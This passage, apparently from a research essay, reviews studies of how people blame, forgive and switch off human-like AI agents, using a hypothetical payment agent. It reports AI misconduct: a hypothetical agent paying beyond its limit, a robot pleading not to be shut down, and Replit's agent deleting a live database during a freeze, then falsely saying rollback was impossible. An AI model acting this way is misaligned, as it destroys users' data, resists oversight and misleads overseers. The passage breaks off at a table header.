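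In these experiments, though, people were mostly judging a company. Someone could feel no anger at software called Charles but still think worse of the investment firm that named it, perhaps because the name seems flippant when customers have lost money.

### Disappointment or perceived intent

Crolic and colleagues attribute the anger to disappointment. In an experiment testing this with 171 people, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain system before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09), so Jamie had fallen further short of expectations. Angry participants were 0.84 points less willing to buy the camera after dealing with Jamie than after dealing with the plain system. But the estimated part of this effect due to expectations was only about 0.07, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

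A better test changed people's expectations directly. The team gave 302 people the angry story and warned half of them that the system was "just a bot" and might not succeed. Without the warning, the company's rating was 3.90 with Jamie and 4.63 with the plain system. With the warning, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25, so the human-like system no longer lowered the company's rating. Crolic and colleagues recommend such warnings to firms. But the gap closed partly because the plain system's rating fell, and the warning did not significantly improve ratings of the company overall.

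In another experiment, where all the participants were angry, the penalty appeared when the chatbot left the problem unresolved and disappeared when the chatbot solved it. This fits the disappointment theory, but it would also fit one based on blame, since people have little reason to blame anyone when they have got what they wanted.

Srinivasan and Abi favour an explanation based on perceived agency. They told 251 people about a real recall of Fiat Chrysler cars, telling some that employees had made the mistake and others that an algorithm had. People attributed more agency to the employees (4.87 against 3.65), held them more responsible (5.11 against 4.53) and thought worse of the company. A statistical analysis linked greater perceived agency to greater responsibility, and greater responsibility to a lower opinion of the company.

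The chain from perceived agency to responsibility to a lower rating of the company is weaker than it looks. Each additional point of perceived agency went with 0.39 more responsibility, and each point of responsibility went with a rating 0.28 lower. Together, these links imply a rating about 0.11 lower for each point of agency. But each point of agency was also separately linked to a rating 0.31 higher, so on balance people who saw more agency in whoever made the error thought slightly better of the company. The comparison was also between people and algorithms, not between named and nameless algorithms. The experiment with Charles did not measure perceived agency, and its participants thought the source of the error hardly more human when it had a name (4.26 against 4.15).

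Cheating is a better test of perceived intent, because a cheater breaks a rule rather than just doing a job badly. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues had the humanoid robot Nico play rock-paper-scissors against people. According to Hart's account in the course *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, each game lasted 20 rounds, and a robot that cheated verbally did so in three of them. Players rated games with cheating less fair and less honest than those without.

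Players also attributed more mental states to the same robot when it cheated than when it didn't. This suggests that a violation can itself make a machine seem to have intentions. A supervisor who has always thought of Nora as software might start to think of it as a devious clerk after discovering the skipped approval, even if Nora had no persona.

The explanation based on raised expectations has the stronger experimental support, because the penalty disappeared when Crolic and colleagues changed those expectations. But their chatbots were only unhelpful. When an agent breaches its permissions, it may matter more whether the operator thinks the agent knew about the £10,000 limit and paid anyway, or thinks the limit was missing from its instructions. None of these experiments varied that belief.

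### Apologies and promises

An apology can restore an operator's trust in an agent even if the agent still has the same fault. When de Visser and colleagues added human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences in trust between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared. A few well-chosen words may therefore have much of the same effect on trust as a human-like appearance.

Apologies may also help most when people are angriest. Workplace Insight (2021) reports research in which people criticised humanoid robots more for service failures, but were more likely to forgive them after a sincere apology. A human-like design could therefore make a failure seem worse at first but easier to forgive after an apology.

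People can often learn something from another person's apology, because admitting fault is unpleasant, and a clerk who has been embarrassed in front of the finance director will probably remember Harlow Paints. A language model can produce an apology whenever someone points out an error, and the apology doesn't change how it will handle the next invoice. To change that, someone has to alter its instructions or tools, or the agent has to store a note that it will read next time.

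Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has fixed the fault. If the agent would promise to be more careful whether or not anyone had, the promise is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%. Now suppose the supervisor runs a test with another Harlow Paints invoice. If a repaired agent always picks the right supplier, and an unrepaired one does so 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the fault is fixed to

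0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%.

A quick test is more useful here than any number of apologies. An apology that explains what went wrong can be more useful than a bare one if it gives the supervisor something to check, but the agent's explanation may be wrong.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from language-model chatbots after a factual error, an invented answer or a biased one. When asked about chatbots' agency, most participants described chatbots as programs or computation. About 15% described AI as able to improve over time. A promise to do better should mean the most to this group, but they would be wrong to rely on it if the agent retains nothing between tasks.

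None of these studies separates the effect of an apology from the effect of a real improvement. To do that, researchers could have some agents apologise after a failure and others say nothing, then make half of each group more reliable. If operators checked an apologetic agent less even when it kept failing, the apology would be harming their calibration.

### Switching off a robot that objects

People can be reluctant to stop a machine even when they have nothing to forgive it for. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the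 task with the others. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be trivial, since a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 42 percentage points. Among people who switched the robot off, those who had heard the plea took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others.

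The robot's personality mattered much less than its plea. Whether it had chatted or kept to the task made no significant difference to how many people switched it off. People hesitated longest when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly objected, averaging 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the objection clashed with people's impression of the robot, so they needed time to make sense of it. The times in that group varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds) that a few very slow people may account for most of the difference. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a plea from a businesslike agent would have no effect.

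Fourteen people left the robot on. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will, so perceived feelings and perceived intentions both seem to have kept people from switching it off. People who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards but did not take longer to switch it off.

In the earlier study, leaving Nao on had no consequences, and three of the people who did so said they had been free to choose. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter told 106 people at the start to turn a robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. That share was no lower than in the earlier study, despite the explicit instruction, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

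This study is the closest to a replication of the 2018 result, but everyone in it heard the robot's request, so it can't show how many people would have left a silent robot on. Some participants may also have guessed that the request was part of the experiment and that they were free to go along with it. People who felt more tension and discomfort were more likely to comply, which could reflect sympathy for the robot or confusion about what to do.

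Őrsi and colleagues also put some participants in charge of the robot and made others its equal. Those in charge took less time to reject the request and more time to accept it. This is slightly reassuring about supervisors, but being in charge of a robot for one session involves much less responsibility than being answerable for an agent's payments.

People seem less likely to refuse to switch off a robot when another person is supervising them. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a game with a cat-like robot and then had to switch it off, after hearing that this would erase its memory and personality. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, the robot begged not to be switched off while a scientist looked on. Everyone eventually switched it off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if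 it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

Horstmann and colleagues describe a harsher experiment, in which Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them gave it the maximum electric shock, compared with 40% in the corresponding study with a human victim. So people can feel for a machine and still do what someone in authority expects of them. An operator's feelings about an agent may matter less than a clear duty to stop it and a colleague who will ask why it is still running.

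The way a machine shuts down also affects how people see it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were watching them. The students then turned it off. In one group, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, and most students described the arm as having died. In the other group, the arm folded up slowly first, and most said it had gone to sleep. This second group also found the arm more likeable and more intelligent than the first group did. The experiment didn't test whether people would refuse to turn the arm off, so it can't show that a gentler shutdown would make anyone more willing to do it.

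All of these machines had bodies, unlike agents such as Nora. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines a related case involving language models, the loss of an AI companion, using discussions in five online communities. Users' reactions depended partly on who they thought had caused the change and whether they thought anyone could reverse it. These users were losing a companion, usually through someone else's decision, whereas operators decide for themselves whether to stop a worker. Still, the users' concern about whether the loss was permanent suggests that operators might find it easier to pause an agent if they know that its settings and records will be kept.

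### What changes when the person is in charge

The participants in these studies were hotel guests, customers, players and students. None of them was responsible for the system, except that Őrsi and colleagues briefly gave some of their participants seniority. None of the studies measured whether operators excuse an agent that exceeds its permissions, so the claim that a friendly persona makes supervisors overlook violations is a conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

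Whether a human-like agent gets more or less forgiveness may depend on its relationship to the person judging it. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, suggests that people see robots as threats when robots can criticise or replace them, and as friends when robots serve them. The title of a paper by Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) reports that workers are "more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human". Nora works for its supervisor, so the supervisor might be more lenient, unless they suspect that the firm bought Nora to replace them.

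Operators also have reasons to be lenient with an agent that customers don't have. A supervisor who recommended Nora may not want to report that it ignored a rule. Stopping it also means that somebody has to process the invoices by hand. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people who left the robot on gave up nothing, so leaving it on was a fairly clear sign of reluctance to turn it off. A supervisor with 300 invoices due by five o'clock may leave Nora running after the payment to Harlow Print without feeling sorry for it.

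## How people divide blame between an agent and the humans around it

Those who could be blamed for the payment to Harlow Print include Nora, the supervisor, whoever left the limit out of the payment tool, and the developer of the model. *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, UNC's summary of psychological research, reports a common worry that blaming robots for harm could shield the people and companies who program and direct them. A name and a personality might make this worse by making the agent easier to blame.

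It isn't obvious that blaming an agent reduces the blame on the people around it. If one boy dares another to throw a stone at a greenhouse, the owner can blame the thrower without excusing the boy who dared him.

### The steps to blame

The path model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people come to blame someone. They first notice that something has violated a norm, then look for someone who caused it. If nobody did, they may feel angry or sad but have no one to blame. If somebody did, they next consider whether that person acted intentionally.

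If the act seems intentional, people then consider the reasons for it and blame the culprit less when those reasons justify it. If it seems unintentional, they ask whether the culprit had a duty to prevent the harm and could have foreseen and prevented it. They blame the culprit only if they think or assume that both are true. Earlier research supports the individual steps, but the first tests of the whole model came from the theorists' own laboratory.

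In Nora's case, the first two steps are clear from the record, since the payment broke the approval rule and Nora sent it. If the supervisor thinks Nora knew about the limit and paid anyway, the next question is why, and wanting to clear the queue before the weekend is a poor excuse. If the supervisor thinks Nora overlooked the rule, the next question is whether Nora had a duty to check it and was able to. A supervisor who calls Nora "careless" is assuming both the duty and the ability.

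People can use the same steps to decide how much to blame a human. Whoever set up the payment tool presumably didn't intend any harm, but building in the £10,000 limit may have been their job, and they could have done so. That judgement doesn't depend on what Nora knew or wanted. Malle and colleagues also cite research in which people expected those higher in an organisation to do more to prevent harm, and blamed them more when it occurred. So the path model doesn't imply that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out.

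Mind attribution matters at several steps in Malle and colleagues' model of blame. In the model, people treat someone as eligible for blame only if the norm applies to them and they can understand it, remember it and change their behaviour accordingly. A baby crying on a plane fails this test, as does a jammed printer. Nora may seem to pass because it can restate the approval rule. Perceived agency also matters when people ask whether Nora meant to skip the approval, what its reasons were, and whether it could have foreseen the result. Perceived experience has no obvious place in the model, though people may find it easier to imagine a selfish motive in something that seems to have feelings.

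People also expect one another to justify blame. Someone can be angry without knowing why, but "he deserves blame, though I can't tell you why" sounds odd. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, attributes this expectation to the harm that blaming can do to the critic and the community as well as to the accused. Almost none of this harm arises with Nora, which won't resent the entry in the log or defend itself at the next team meeting. People may therefore need less evidence to blame an agent than to blame a colleague.

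Some researchers question whether people reason in this order. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that people blame automatically and then revise the evidence to fit. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgements of blame and cause may influence each other. On either view, the supervisor might first decide that the payment was Nora's fault and only then see an intention behind it. The rock-paper-scissors players who attributed more mental states to a robot when it cheated may have done something similar. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correlation between seeing a mind and assigning blame which came first. To find out, they have to vary how much of a mind the AI seems to have.

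### A hundred points to divide

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports a survey followed by two experiments. In the survey, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that put high-status staff first in the queue for Covid vaccines. They divided responsibility, as percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer and 34.8% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Joo also tried to separate perceived agency from perceived experience, but the paper reports identical coefficients for two different outcomes, so that part of the analysis is unreliable.

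In the first experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that distributed vaccines unfairly or censored important news. Some read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. Others read about an AI with no name or hobbies. They all rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was Tony, a fun-loving guy who plays the guitar. This time participants divided 100 points of responsibility among a list of parties, including the team that managed the AI.

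| Party | Separate ratings (1–7): plain AI | Separate ratings: "Tay" | Share of 100 points: plain AI | Share of 100 points: "Tony" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| AI management team | not listed | not listed | 31.0 | 30.1 |

When people divided points of blame, the AI seems to have become a scapegoat, since it gained 4.4 points and the company lost 6.3. When they rated each party separately, the AI's rating rose, but the company's didn't fall, although it had plenty of room to. It rose by 0.41, which could be due to chance.

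Some of this conflict comes from the response scale. When the total is fixed, one party can gain points only if another loses them. The separate ratings can be converted to shares by subtracting 1 from each, so that "not at all" at fault counts as zero, and dividing each result by their total. The company's share is then 31.3% (4.63 of 14.79) with the plain AI and 30.7% (5.04 of 16.43) with Tay. Its share falls even though people thought it more at fault with Tay. A researcher who had asked only for shares might have concluded that Tay's dog and hiking trips led people to blame the company less.

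The fixed total explains only part of the company's loss in the second experiment. If Tony's extra 4.4 points had come from the other parties in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points instead of 6.3. The remaining 4.9 points might be a real shift of blame away from the company, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size among 101 people.

Joo also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. The p-values were 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, but two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each. A one-tailed test is particularly hard to justify for the company, because Joo hadn't predicted which party would benefit. The evidence that a persona leads people to blame the AI more is stronger, since the effect appeared on both scales and the separate ratings gave a p-value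 of 0.02.

An insurer who has to split a £14,200 loss needs shares of blame that add up to 100%. Asking people to rate the company's blame separately is a better way to find out whether they excuse it. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment divided 100 points of accountability, so giving the AI employee more points meant giving someone else fewer.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the personas. Participants who read about Tony also read that he had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions", so they did not have to judge for themselves whether he could act intentionally, which is a step in the path model. The story about Tay had no such sentence, but in it Tay "determined the order" of vaccination, whereas in the plain version the program "was used to determine" it, which implies that a person was using the program. In both experiments, the persona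 raised ratings of the AI's mind only from a little over 2 to about 3 out of 7. Even Tony received less than half as much responsibility as the company.

### Who chose the means

How much an AI decides for itself can affect blame far more than Tay's or Tony's persona did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people about Henry Brown and an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the bank. About 55 people read each version and rated Brown and the AI separately for blame, from 0 to 100.

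When Brown chose hacking as the method, people gave him a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the AI chose it, Brown's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal, which made no detectable difference to the scores (49 for Brown and 73 for the AI).

This fits the path model quite well. When Brown ordered a bank hack, he acted intentionally and without a good reason. When he asked for quick money instead, he did not intend the crime, so people had to consider whether he could have foreseen it. Their ratings of how well he could have done so fell from about 81 for the ordered hack to about 42.

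Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average blame for each role, depending on who filled it.

| Role | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Carried out the hacking on orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asked only for quick money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose to hack and did it | 74 | 94 |

People blamed the human at least 20 points more than the AI in every role. The gap was largest, at 40 points, when the hacker was following orders, perhaps because a person can refuse them. The gap may be smaller in other stories. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found fairly similar levels of blame for a human, a group and a robot in an experiment with 513 people.

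Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy but not its persona. In every version it was a "powerful, multipurpose AI" with no name, face or manner, so the experiment can't show how giving an agent a human name like Nora affects blame. Blaming a more autonomous agent more, and its user less, also isn't clearly a mistake, because a user who never mentioned hacking is less to blame than one who ordered it.

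Several other studies link autonomy to blame. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) gave 347 participants a story about an AI that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the AI, the more blame shifted to it from its user, and the size of the shift depended on how reckless participants thought the AI was. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed the user of a self-driving vehicle less than the driver of an ordinary one for the same harm. Blame shifted towards other parties as the human became less involved.

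A study of robots by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan covers a position closer to that of Nora's supervisor. According to NC State's announcement of the study, participants usually blamed the robot when they read that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. The word "only" is odd, because monitoring gives the human a duty to prevent harm. Under the path model, a person whose job is to watch for errors should be an obvious candidate for blame, at least if they had time to step in.

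### Adding another culprit

Accounts of AI failures typically mention the AI and its user but leave out many other people who contributed. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer, who had failed to run adequate security tests before releasing the AI. When the AI had chosen to hack, people blamed the developer most, at 82. Blame for Brown, the human user, fell from 50 in the version without the developer to 36, and blame for the AI fell from 74 to 68. Only the drop for Brown was statistically significant, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer reduces blame for the human user but not for the AI.

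That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The drop in Brown's blame had a p-value of 0.044 and did not differ significantly from the drop in the AI's. The comparison is also between different groups of participants who read different stories. In the new story, Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. That should have increased his blame, so the developer's presence may have reduced it by more than 14 points. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer made no difference to his blame.

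An additional party can reduce the blame a person receives even if that party isn't human. In another version, with no additional person, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen to hack, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to lower Brown's rating to blame another party. Blame can apparently shift between parties even when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, though Joo's separate ratings showed no sign of this.

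An incident report could have the same effect. A report on the payment to Harlow Print that lists the model, the supplier search and the payment tool would be more accurate than one that mentions only the supervisor and Nora, but it might also make the supervisor look less at fault.

### When the cause is unclear

Carro and Lagnado gave people stories that stated who did what. Operators often have to find that out themselves, and they may suspect an agent less if it seems intelligent.

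Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people play a game for money against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, each player chose to ask for more or give way. A player who asked while the other gave way won 100 yen, and the other won 20. If both asked, both lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything. The researchers had falsely told participants that people earned 500 yen on average. The opponent's choices followed a random order that made 500 yen impossible to reach, so every participant fell short, and no one was clearly to blame.

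The participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the poor result. Those who credited the robot with more agency held it less responsible relative to themselves (r = −0.43), while those who credited it with more experience held it more responsible (r = 0.34). The agency result is the opposite of what Gray and colleagues' findings on punishment would suggest. Kawai and colleagues explain that people find it hard to believe that an intelligent robot caused the failure, so they look for the cause in themselves.

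If that is right, perceived agency makes people less likely to suspect the agent while the cause is unknown, but makes them blame it more once they know it caused the problem. A supervisor who thinks highly of Nora might first suspect a typing error in the supplier list, then judge Nora harshly after learning that the list was fine.

The evidence for this is weak. Kawai and colleagues measured participants' perceptions of the robot but didn't try to change them, and all the participants were Japanese people in their twenties. The main score subtracts the participant's own responsibility from the partner's, so a lower score could mean less blame for the robot or more for oneself. The correlations for the computer were in the same direction as those for the robot but were smaller and not significant, so it isn't clear that the robot's body mattered. On average, people held themselves more responsible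 than their partner, whichever partner they had.

Kawai and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments in which robots received more blame rather than less. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) studied a robot's autonomy and transparency, and found that people gave the robot more of the credit or blame when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. An agent that visibly acts on its own may therefore attract blame for results it didn't affect.

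In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also didn't tell participants who was at fault, but they found that people put more of the responsibility on the human. In four experiments with about 1,800 people in total, the story was about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loan applications. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a slider from 0 to 100. When the team had misfiled some applications, the first human received 54 points with a human partner and 65 with an AI partner. In the other comparisons, the first human also received more points with an AI partner, by 7 to 14 points.

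Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question them. Perceived mind did not explain the difference. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so they may have just repeated their earlier judgement.

Like Joo's 100 points, the slider can't distinguish blaming the human more from blaming the AI less. It also left out the bank's managers and the AI's developer. When people know nothing about two human employees, they have no reason to blame one more than the other, so an even split is the natural answer. They have no such default for a human and an AI, and their answers for that pair varied much more.

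The apparent contradiction between these results and Carro and Lagnado's seems to come mainly from whether the stories specified who made the decision. Carro and Lagnado said outright that the AI had decided to hack the bank, and people blamed it. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't say who had decided, and people seem to have assumed that the human was in charge.

### Blaming the agent for one's own mistake

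Nora's supervisor has a personal interest in blaming Nora, because blame that doesn't fall on Nora may fall on the supervisor. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports that people hold AI morally responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. According to Joo's summary, people who shared a decision with an AI tended to claim responsibility when the outcome was good and shift it to the AI when the outcome was bad. Joo adds that the pattern again differed depending on whether people divided a fixed total or rated each party separately.

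This seems to conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that participants took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, but the two teams made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment allows both comparisons, because its 601 participants either imagined being on the bank's team or judged someone else who was.

| Partner | Share kept when judging oneself | Share given to someone else in the same position |
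|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 64 |
| Human | 45 | 55 |

People were about 8 points easier on themselves than on someone else when the partner was an AI, which is the kind of bias Dong and Bocian describe, and about 10 points easier when the partner was human. So they shifted responsibility onto a human colleague at least as readily as onto an AI. They also assigned less responsibility to an AI partner than to a human one, whether they were judging themselves or someone else.

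In these stories the AI was just a system. A persona might make it more like a human colleague, and so make it more convincing to shift one's own share of the blame onto it. The manager who said that the team asks "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" may be an example. But the manager could shift blame onto a nameless system too. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared car warning systems and found that people divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they saw both systems as mere tools.

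### Judging a story and judging one's own agent

Most of this evidence comes from people who read a few paragraphs about strangers. The stories include many of the facts that an operator would have to find out. In Carro and Lagnado's story, which begins "Investigations confirmed", the AI decides "autonomously". Nora's supervisor, by contrast, has a payment record and a complaint from Harlow Paints. Readers also choose from the researchers' list of suspects, whereas the supervisor has to think of the payment tool without a prompt.

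Readers also have nothing to lose. Live experiments can avoid this problem, but they are rare. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes one in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, miscounted the items people had found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most participants argued with the robot, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. This shows that people will blame a robot directly when real money is at stake. The account doesn't mention a comparison with a plain machine, so the human form may not have been the reason. The participants were also harmed by the robot's mistake and weren't responsible for supervising it.

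Unlike these participants, a supervisor has reasons to be careful. Colleagues can challenge the log entry, and if the fault is still there next month, the supervisor will have to explain the second payment too. Experiments with outsiders can't show whether such reasons outweigh the wish to avoid blame, and blame ratings don't show whether people would stop investigating once they had named a culprit.

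But outsiders do judge failures like Nora's. The finance director, the suppliers and perhaps a journalist will read a short account of the payment and form a view of the people involved, much as Joo's participants did. Those who read that "Nora got careless" may blame Nora more than those who read that the payment system sent the money. Based on the separate ratings, they probably won't think better of whoever set up the payment tool, provided the account mentions that person.

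## How explaining failures by intention can lead to the wrong repair

Someone at the firm will use the log entry "Nora got careless" to decide what to change before the next invoice arrives. A supervisor who accepts that explanation will probably add "take more care" to the agent's instructions or stop using the agent. If the supervisor learns that the supplier search lists Harlow Print first and that the payment tool accepts any amount, they can change the search and the tool instead.

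A design explanation suggests more repairs because it covers more of the system. The agent may have had a permission it didn't need, or it may not have had the information that there were two Harlows. A tool may have returned misleading results. Perhaps nobody tested the agent on suppliers with similar names. The fault may also lie in the model's training, which the firm can't change but can work around. A reprimand fixes none of these problems, and a new instruction mainly helps with the missing information.

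Users still often choose to change the instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to various failures by an agent. Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, at 36%. The users partly matched the remedy to the failure, tending to propose changing permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority and checking by hand when it had misreported its work. But users who had experienced a failure were more likely than those who had only imagined it to propose changing the instructions or checking by hand, and less likely to propose changing permissions.

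The team calls the experienced users pragmatic, which may be true, since an instruction takes a minute to write and in some products may be the only thing a user can change. But an instruction is a weak remedy for an agent that already ignores instructions, which is a common complaint. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,623 failure descriptions from Reddit, and 13% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction.

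### How a written account steers the remedy

The wording of an incident report can influence what its readers want to fix. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction company staff one of three reports about the same real accident and asked for three corrective actions. One was the original report, a single story centred on workers' errors. The researchers wrote the other two, one analysing the company's systems and the other reproducing each person's account in full.

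About 28% of the proposals from readers of the error-centred report focused on the people involved, compared with 8% for the systems report and 5% for the report with everyone's account. Only readers of the error-centred report proposed punishing anyone, in four of their 99 proposals.

Most proposals in every group concerned the system, even among readers of the error-centred report. Of that group's 27 people-focused proposals, 15 only said what somebody should have done, which isn't really a repair. The researchers' versions of the report also included information that the original had left out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the missing facts. In practice, the wording and the omissions often go together. "Nora got careless" is a poor guide to repair partly because it doesn't mention the search or the payment tool.

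Heraghty and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the proposals would have prevented another accident.

### Why "it was careless" can end the search

People readily explain a robot's behaviour by what it wanted or believed. *People's explanations of robot behavior subtly reveal mental state inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compared explanations of human and robot behaviour and found that people used the same basic kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, but at different rates.

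Malle's wider theory distinguishes the reasons for an action from the background to those reasons, such as a person's upbringing or a robot's programming. For example, "Nora thought the invoice came from Harlow Print" gives a reason, and "Nora takes the first match" gives the background to it. Everyday language can express both, so an operator who starts with the reason can go on to ask what led to it.

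It is also hard to tell what speakers believe from the words they choose. *Mental state attribution to robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies. People generally attributed mental states more to humans than to robots, and more to robots than to computers, but what they reported sometimes conflicted with measures of their behaviour or brain activity. A supervisor who writes that Nora "panicked" may mean it literally or as shorthand.

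Explaining a failure by intention becomes a problem when the investigation stops there. "She was in a hurry" often explains a colleague's mistake well enough, because everyone knows how hurrying leads to mistakes and the colleague can slow down. For an AI agent like Nora, it doesn't identify anything the supervisor can inspect, unless the instructions set a deadline. The explanation still sounds complete, though, and once the supervisor has thought "if only Nora had checked", telling Nora to check seems like the obvious remedy.

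Operators can also go from "Nora got careless" to "Nora is careless", treating one failure as a lasting trait. The firm might then replace Nora with another agent, connect it to the same search and pay the wrong Harlow again. The firm might also start checking the amount on every invoice, although Nora had always read the amounts correctly.

Repeating the failed task can distinguish a general trait from a specific fault. Suppose carelessness means that Nora picks the wrong supplier on a random 1% of invoices. If the supervisor enters the Harlow Paints invoice three more times in a test copy of the system, a careless Nora has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) of getting all three wrong. If the order of the search results caused the error, all three attempts will fail. Checking 20 other payments would tell the supervisor much less, because a careless Nora would get all 20 right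 about 82% of the time.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language.

According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. He had also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it still made changes.

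According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted "our entire database without permission" during the freeze, so the question already contained the accusation. The agent agreed that it had. Fortune (2025) reports that it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries", meaning database searches that returned nothing. Screenshots described in Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* show it admitting to a "catastrophic error in judgement". It also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, because it had "destroyed all database versions".

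The agent's confession to the deletion was accurate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and called this "unacceptable". But the agent was wrong that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr got its data back, and says the agent's claim nearly prevented this. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

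Nobody has established that the agent panicked. The empty results may well have come just before the deletion, and a log could confirm that, but it couldn't show that anything like fear connected the two. Even the reported size of the loss may be based partly on what the agent said, since the figures in SaaStr's account also appear in the agent's confession.

The table gives two possible explanations for each part of the incident, one by intention and one by design, alongside the changes that SaaStr says Replit announced within 72 hours.

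| What happened | Intentional explanation | Design explanation | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
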